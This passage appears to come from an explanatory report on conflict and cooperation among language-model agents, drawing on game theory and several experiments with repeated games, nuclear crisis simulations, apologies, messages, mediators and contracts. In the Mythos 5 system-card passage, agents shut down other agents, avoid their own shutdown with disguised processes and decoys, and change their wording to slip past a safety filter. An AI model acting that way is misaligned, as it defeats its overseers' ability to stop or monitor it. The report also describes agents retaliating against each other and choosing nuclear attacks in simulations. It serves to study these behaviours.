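The experiment had no payoff table either, so whether fighting was a mistake depends on what the agents valued. Suppose getting its own version accepted is worth 1 to an agent, and fighting lowers each agent's payoff by c. Three evenly matched agents can expect 1/3 − c each if they all fight and 1/3 each if they hold a fair contest. An agent that attacks alone and locks the others out gets close to 1, and they get 0. As long as c is below 1/3, the payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with conflicting goals can all gain from a truce, although each would gain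 more by attacking alone. But this assumes that the agents care only about winning. An agent trying to serve its user might prefer to stop and ask which version people want.

The conflict could also begin without a betrayal. When an agent followed its instructions and installed its own version, it displaced another agent's. The damage looked the same to the other agent as deliberate sabotage.

The blog post also questions how often such conflicts would happen in practice. Anthropic's researchers created the contradiction and gave the agents full administrator rights, two conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case and published no code. The 98% figure therefore can't be used to predict how conflicts between agents usually end. The post recommends giving agents only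 the access they need, which would again limit the harm retaliation can do.

### How misread motives can replace a betrayal

According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the political scientist Robert Jervis, author of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), showed that leaders' biased readings of an opponent's intentions can produce spirals of hostility from harmless beginnings. In this spiral model, one state acts to protect itself, and another mistakes this for preparation for an attack. The second state arms in response, and the first takes that as proof of hostile intent, though both may believe throughout that they are only defending themselves.

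A similar process could explain how Anthropic's agents behaved. An agent that finds its work gone might suspect a saboteur or another agent with different instructions. Either would explain the missing work equally well, so the loss alone is no reason to favour sabotage. If the agent assumes sabotage and retaliates, the other agent may respond as a saboteur would, even if it is only defending itself, and the first agent can mistake that response for confirmation.

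The truces give some support to this explanation, since agents often stopped fighting once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. However, Anthropic didn't test whether telling the agents about the conflict at the start would have prevented the fighting. Misunderstanding also can't fully explain the fighting, because the agents' goals did conflict.

An accident described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 comes closer to Jervis's case. Agents assigned maths problems were sometimes started in the same workspace by mistake, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Each could in principle have solved its problem without stopping the others, but many shut the others down and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by using disguised processes and decoys.

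Some of these agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was shutting them down for using certain words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. An agent that blamed a filter would not have thought to forgive another agent. Misunderstanding may not explain all of the conflict, though, because the shared limit gave the agents some reason to compete. Anthropic found only one incident of this kind in its monitoring.

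### Early simulations of conflict between nations

Agents can also choose how far to escalate in simulated international crises, which researchers have run with models from several companies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play rival nations for 14 turns. The agents could choose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all since replaced by newer ones, and ran each scenario ten times.

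Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and a nation's score for a turn was the sum of its actions' scores. Some runs began with no attack, while others began just after one nation had invaded another or launched a cyberattack on it. The table gives the average score per nation for the four models with safety training.

| Model | No initial attack | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
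|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

An initial attack made little difference to the average score. Only Llama 2 showed a fairly clear increase, of a little over 1 point. But the average covers all eight nations, so even strong retaliation by the victim might hardly change it.

Conflict could develop even in runs that began without an attack. GPT-3.5's average score in those runs rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper mistakenly gives 256%). Every model's score rose between the start and the end, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 chose nuclear action an average of 1.2 times per run, and Llama 2 an average of 0.4 times. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose it far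 more often, in about 7% of its actions.

All the models built up their armed forces, and Rivera and colleagues suggest that the agents equated military spending with security. In one run, a GPT-3.5 agent launched a nuclear attack on a nation because that nation had acquired nuclear weapons. The attack partly fits the spiral model, but the agent also said it wanted to dominate the region.

Even without an initial attack, the agents' written goals sometimes conflicted, since some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues warn that their results depend on the prompts and describe the study as a proof of concept.

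### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne ran 21 simulated crises between pairs of nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. Payne ranked the 30 possible actions from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the ranking.

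Opponents chose a lower level of action next after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves, which included threats as well as attacks, and after 18% of moves at or above the level of limited nuclear use. Without the corresponding rate after non-nuclear moves, these figures don't show whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less likely to de-escalate.

Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear move a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

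Like JOSS's stray defections, these accidents could only make the conflict worse. The player responsible didn't always try to repair the damage. After one of its own accidents, Gemini planned to benefit from looking more willing to take risks than it was, whereas a player following contrite tit-for-tat would have made amends. Payne's main results don't compare how opponents responded to accidents and to deliberate moves, so they don't show how many of the spirals began by accident.

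How far the games escalated depended heavily on which two models played. In a scenario about defending an alliance, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. One of them slowly lost territory throughout.

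Recognising a spiral didn't reliably stop it. In one game, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply, arguing that backing down would encourage rivals elsewhere.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling, but the rules partly explain it. The player that chose the higher level of action generally gained territory from the other, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two levels, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory.

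Other features of the simulation encouraged hostility. One player in each game was the designated aggressor, and the players' briefings described their opponents as threatening. Older moves gradually faded from the models' record of the game, but major betrayals did not. The games can show how a conflict grows between players who already distrust each other, but not whether misread motives would start one between players who don't.

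GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear signalling in games without a deadline, but typically went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear attack in games with one. This fits the logic of games with a known end. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

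## How cooperation is restored

In a run of mutual defection, the first player to cooperate can expect to get 0 points in that round instead of 1, while the other player gets 5. Cooperating first is worthwhile only if the other player believes the cooperation will continue and cooperates too. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, and players A and B each decide whether to return to tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation, or to keep defecting. The table shows their expected points, A's first.

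| | B returns to tit-for-tat | B keeps defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns to tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A keeps defecting** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B returns to tit-for-tat, A earns 30 by doing the same and only 14 by defecting. A should return to tit-for-tat if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that B will too. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone.

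A promise to cooperate is still hard to believe. If B plans to keep defecting, it earns 14 points if A trusts it and 10 if A doesn't, so it has a reason to make the same promise an honest player would. The possible remedies differ in what they require to overcome this problem.

| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Generous or contrite rules | Players who already follow them |
| Free apologies and promises | A partner who believes them |
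| Apologies with compensation | A way to transfer points |
| Reputation | A record that later partners can see and interpret |
| A mediator | A third party that both players trust to move for them |
| A contract | Someone to enforce the payments |

### What an apology has to cost

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites evolutionary models in which apology and forgiveness help players recover from failures in a continuing agreement. In these models, strategies that score well spread through a population, so apologising can last only if it helps players who made a mistake more than it helps players who defect on purpose. Whether it does depends on how much payoff a player gives up to apologise.

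Suppose A defects on B, apologises and hands over some of its points, and B then forgives A. Defecting gained A 2 points, so if the payment is less than 2, A can profit by defecting and apologising repeatedly. With a payment of 3, B gets back everything it lost and A ends up 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated. Together they lose only 1 point, because the payment just moves points between them. Two contrite tit-for-tat players together lose 2 points after a slip.

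A larger payment can also show what A intends to do next. Suppose B will defect forever unless it accepts the apology, and there is a 90% chance of another round after each one. If A plans to defect again, a successful apology is worth 3.6 points to it, since it has a 90% chance of earning 5 instead of 1 once more. If A plans to cooperate from now on, the apology is worth 18 points. A would therefore gain by paying between 3.6 and 18 points only if it plans to cooperate, whereas it would gain from a free apology either way. People seem to judge apologies similarly. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people saw costlier apologies as more sincere.

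### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested apologies with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words, and gave its reason. Each then saw the other's answers and chose its next move. The study produced 8,640 records, 8,160 with free apologies and 480 in which an apologising agent could also offer compensation.

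In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The table shows roughly how often each player cooperated after a free apology.

| Model | After one-sided defection: defector | After one-sided defection: victim | After mutual defection: apologiser | After mutual defection: partner |
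|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs almost always returned to cooperation after mutual defection. Both models apologised nearly every time, so there is no comparison group to show whether the apologies were the cause. They may not have been, since the older GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection in Pal and colleagues' one-round test without any apology.

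One-sided defection was harder to repair. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents that had defected were nearly always ready to cooperate, but their victims retaliated about a third of the time for GPT-5.5 and more than half the time for Gemini. Retaliation can start a cycle in which the two agents take turns defecting.

Claude and Mistral sometimes didn't apologise, so their behaviour with and without an apology can be compared. After defecting on a cooperator, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it hadn't (94%). Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 such trials without earlier history, both agents apologised and then both defected.

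In the compensation experiment, an agent could take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers one-sided defections, with 30 trials per model. The last three columns include only trials in which the defector took on some of its partner's points.

| Model | Trials with payment | Average payment | Defector cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
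| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The best evidence that payment matters comes from Gemini's trials. In the 22 trials in which Gemini apologised without paying, it always cooperated next, but its victim defected in 18 of them. All eight victims who received a payment cooperated. If paying made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But Gemini chose when to pay, so it may have paid mostly in versions of the game where the victim was likely to cooperate anyway. GPT-5.5 paid in all but one trial, so there is almost nothing to compare its perfect record with.

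Payment didn't help the other two models. Claude pairs returned to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without one. Mistral always paid, but only one of its 30 victims cooperated.

Some agents may have failed to cooperate because they mixed up the two moves, which the prompt called Option A (defect) and Option B (cooperate). After one defection, a Claude agent gave up 2 points and suggested that both agents choose Option A so that both would do better. Both then defected. Mistral's victims also recommended Option A while writing about rebuilding trust. These agents' apologies may therefore have been sincere rather than deceptive.

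The payoffs may also have discouraged cooperation. In one of the three versions, mutual cooperation gave each player 5 penalty points, the same as the average from alternating between 0 and 10. Steady cooperation therefore had no advantage over alternating retaliation, and defecting on a cooperator saved 5 points instead of 2. Claude cooperated much less after apologising in this version than in the other two, and Mistral's rate, already low, was also lowest in this version.

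The experimenters supplied every past outcome, so no agent had actually played through a feud with its partner. Each trial ended after one more move, so an agent could pay and then defect without consequences, and the results can't show whether restored cooperation would last. Each model also played only against a copy of itself. A GPT-5.5 agent might get a very different response if it apologised to a Mistral agent.

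### Messages and lessons

Messages are easiest to trust when nobody gains by lying. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt in which each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and one who hunts the stag earns 0 if anyone else hunts a hare. When each agent could announce one word before moving, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. A hare hunter gains nothing by persuading others to hunt the stag, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains by persuading the other player to cooperate. The result may therefore not carry over to agents that are already defecting against each other.

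Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game where agents could pay to punish one another. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. The researchers attribute the drop to agents who signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot was multiplied by 4, everyone who could send messages contributed, and payoffs rose from 457.9 to 480.0. Contributing involves no sacrifice at that factor, because a player gets back all it contributes even if nobody else does.

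They compared messages with a training curriculum, a series of simpler games played before the public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the record, and the agents saw these lessons in later prompts. The full curriculum lowered the average payoff by 27.4%, from 211.7 to 153.6. The lessons themselves seem to have caused the drop, because agents that played the same games but received bland advice averaged 251.1. One agent defected in the first round of the final game because it had learned from the lessons to expect mutual defection. Monoli and colleagues suspected that agents' own notes can have a similar effect.

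Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple messages may be more reliable than curriculum training, but their main results for the two methods come from different games. In the public goods game with a multiplication factor of 1.6, messages lowered payoffs by 31%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The baseline groups, which had neither messages nor a curriculum, averaged 184.4 in one comparison and 211.7 in the other, although they seem to have played the same game.

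Messages can also make an agent's moves steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models exchange one sentence before each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average chance that an agent would change its move from one round to the next fell from 69% to 23%. A low rate doesn't by itself show that cooperation was restored, because agents stuck in mutual defection never change their moves. Cooperation also increased, but Lorè and colleagues didn't measure how often pairs recovered after a defection.

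Once an agent breaks its promises, messages lose much of their effect. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran the same stag hunt for five rounds and made one of the four agents announce "stag" every time but hunt a hare. The other agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Their messages couldn't restore cooperation, because the rules required all four agents to hunt the stag and one never did.

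Telling agents that some messages were hidden from them also reduced cooperation, even when nobody lied. All four agents cooperated in just 5% of rounds when they were told they could see only their two neighbours' messages, but in every round when the researchers hid the same messages without telling them. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the agents who were told worried about what the unseen players intended. But the prompt that didn't mention the hidden messages also left out the number of players, so those agents may have been unable to tell that anyone was missing.

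### Mediators, contracts and reputation

Outside mechanisms can let agents cooperate without having to trust each other's promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. It doesn't count non-binding messages as a solution to a one-round dilemma, because defecting still earns an agent more whatever messages were sent.

A **mediator** is a third party that players can allow to move for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Then neither player has to cooperate while expecting the other to defect, and delegating never scores less than defecting. If both delegate, each earns 3. If one delegates and the other defects, the mediator also defects, so the player who delegated earns 1 instead of the 0 they would get by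 cooperating.

A **contract** sets payments before the players move. If a player who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points, the defector earns 2 instead of 5 and the cooperator earns 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The payment equals full compensation after a defection, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the defector to offer it.

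**Repetition** is the ordinary repeated game. With **reputation**, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's past actions. Tewolde and colleagues tested a basic version that showed the partner's recent rounds and an extended version that also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in every combination. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents could see the last three rounds. When the games used mediators or contracts, each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. The scores in the table are scaled so that universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1.

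| | No mechanism | Repetition | Basic reputation | Extended reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
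| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| All models | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All models, prisoner's dilemma only | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Contracts worked best on average, but they moved points between players. Gemini's scores above 1 mean it earned more than its share of the points from full cooperation. Claude scored much lower with contracts than with mediators, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to the models that still defected. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its average varied widely between the three repeats.

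Mediators only work if agents use them. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain their lower scores. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users moving to whichever models scored best, mediators, contracts and repetition all reached at least 0.99. Models that handled a mechanism badly became rarer in this simulation, but no model learned to handle it better.

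Reputation did worst, probably because the models punished defectors regardless of why they had defected. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. An agent that punishes a defector then has a defection on its own record, so its next partner may punish it. Avoiding this requires distinguishing justified defections from unjustified ones, as contrite tit-for-tat does. The extended record contained the information needed to do this, but the models scored slightly lower with it.

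The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. In games with reputation, uncertainty about the other player appeared in 58% of their explanations, and reciprocity didn't appear at all.

CoopEval tested whether these mechanisms can establish cooperation, not whether they can restore it. The agents using mediators and contracts played a single round with no earlier defection. In principle, a mediator should work just as well after mutual defection, since delegating never scores less than defecting, regardless of earlier rounds. But an agent that distrusts its partner may also distrust a mediator or contract that the partner proposed.

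### What it costs to keep trying

A player that tries to end a feud gives the other player a chance to exploit it. When Gemini agents apologised without paying, their partners usually defected. In 17 of 30 trials, a Mistral agent paid for its defection and then cooperated while its victim defected. Jung and colleagues told some agents to stay cooperative, and these agents cooperated less when most of their partners had no such instruction.

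Cooperating for too long lowered agents' scores in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 usually kept trying to cooperate with an agent that broke its promise every round, and they earned 0.45 points a round. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually stopped cooperating for good and earned 2.42. Hunting the stag always earned 0 in these games and hunting a hare earned 3, so Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 must have chosen the hare in only 15% of rounds. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 chose it in about 81%, close to the rate for an agent that trusted the promise once and never again.

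These habits may not be fixed traits of the models. GPT-4o switched permanently to defection in every trial in two groups of four agents, but in fewer than half the trials in groups of five or six.

Giving up at once can also be a mistake. In another version, the unreliable agent hunted the stag half the time. If the other three had always hunted it too, they would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the 3 they could get from hunting hares. Instead, their cooperation fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth, and they averaged 2.37 points.

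After one broken promise, the honest agents can't tell whether the liar will defect every time or only half the time. If both seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it always defects is now two-thirds. The table compares three possible responses, assuming the three honest agents all choose the same one.

| Response after the first broken promise | Average points over 4 more rounds | Over 9 more rounds |
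|---|---|---|
| Hunt hares from now on | 12 | 27 |
| Hunt the stag once more, and continue only if it works | 11.7 | 28.3 |
| Hunt the stag every time | 6.7 | 15 |

Trying once more to restore cooperation earns almost as much as giving up in the short game, and more in the longer one. Always cooperating earns little more than half as much as giving up, even though there is a one-in-three chance that the other agent would cooperate half the time.
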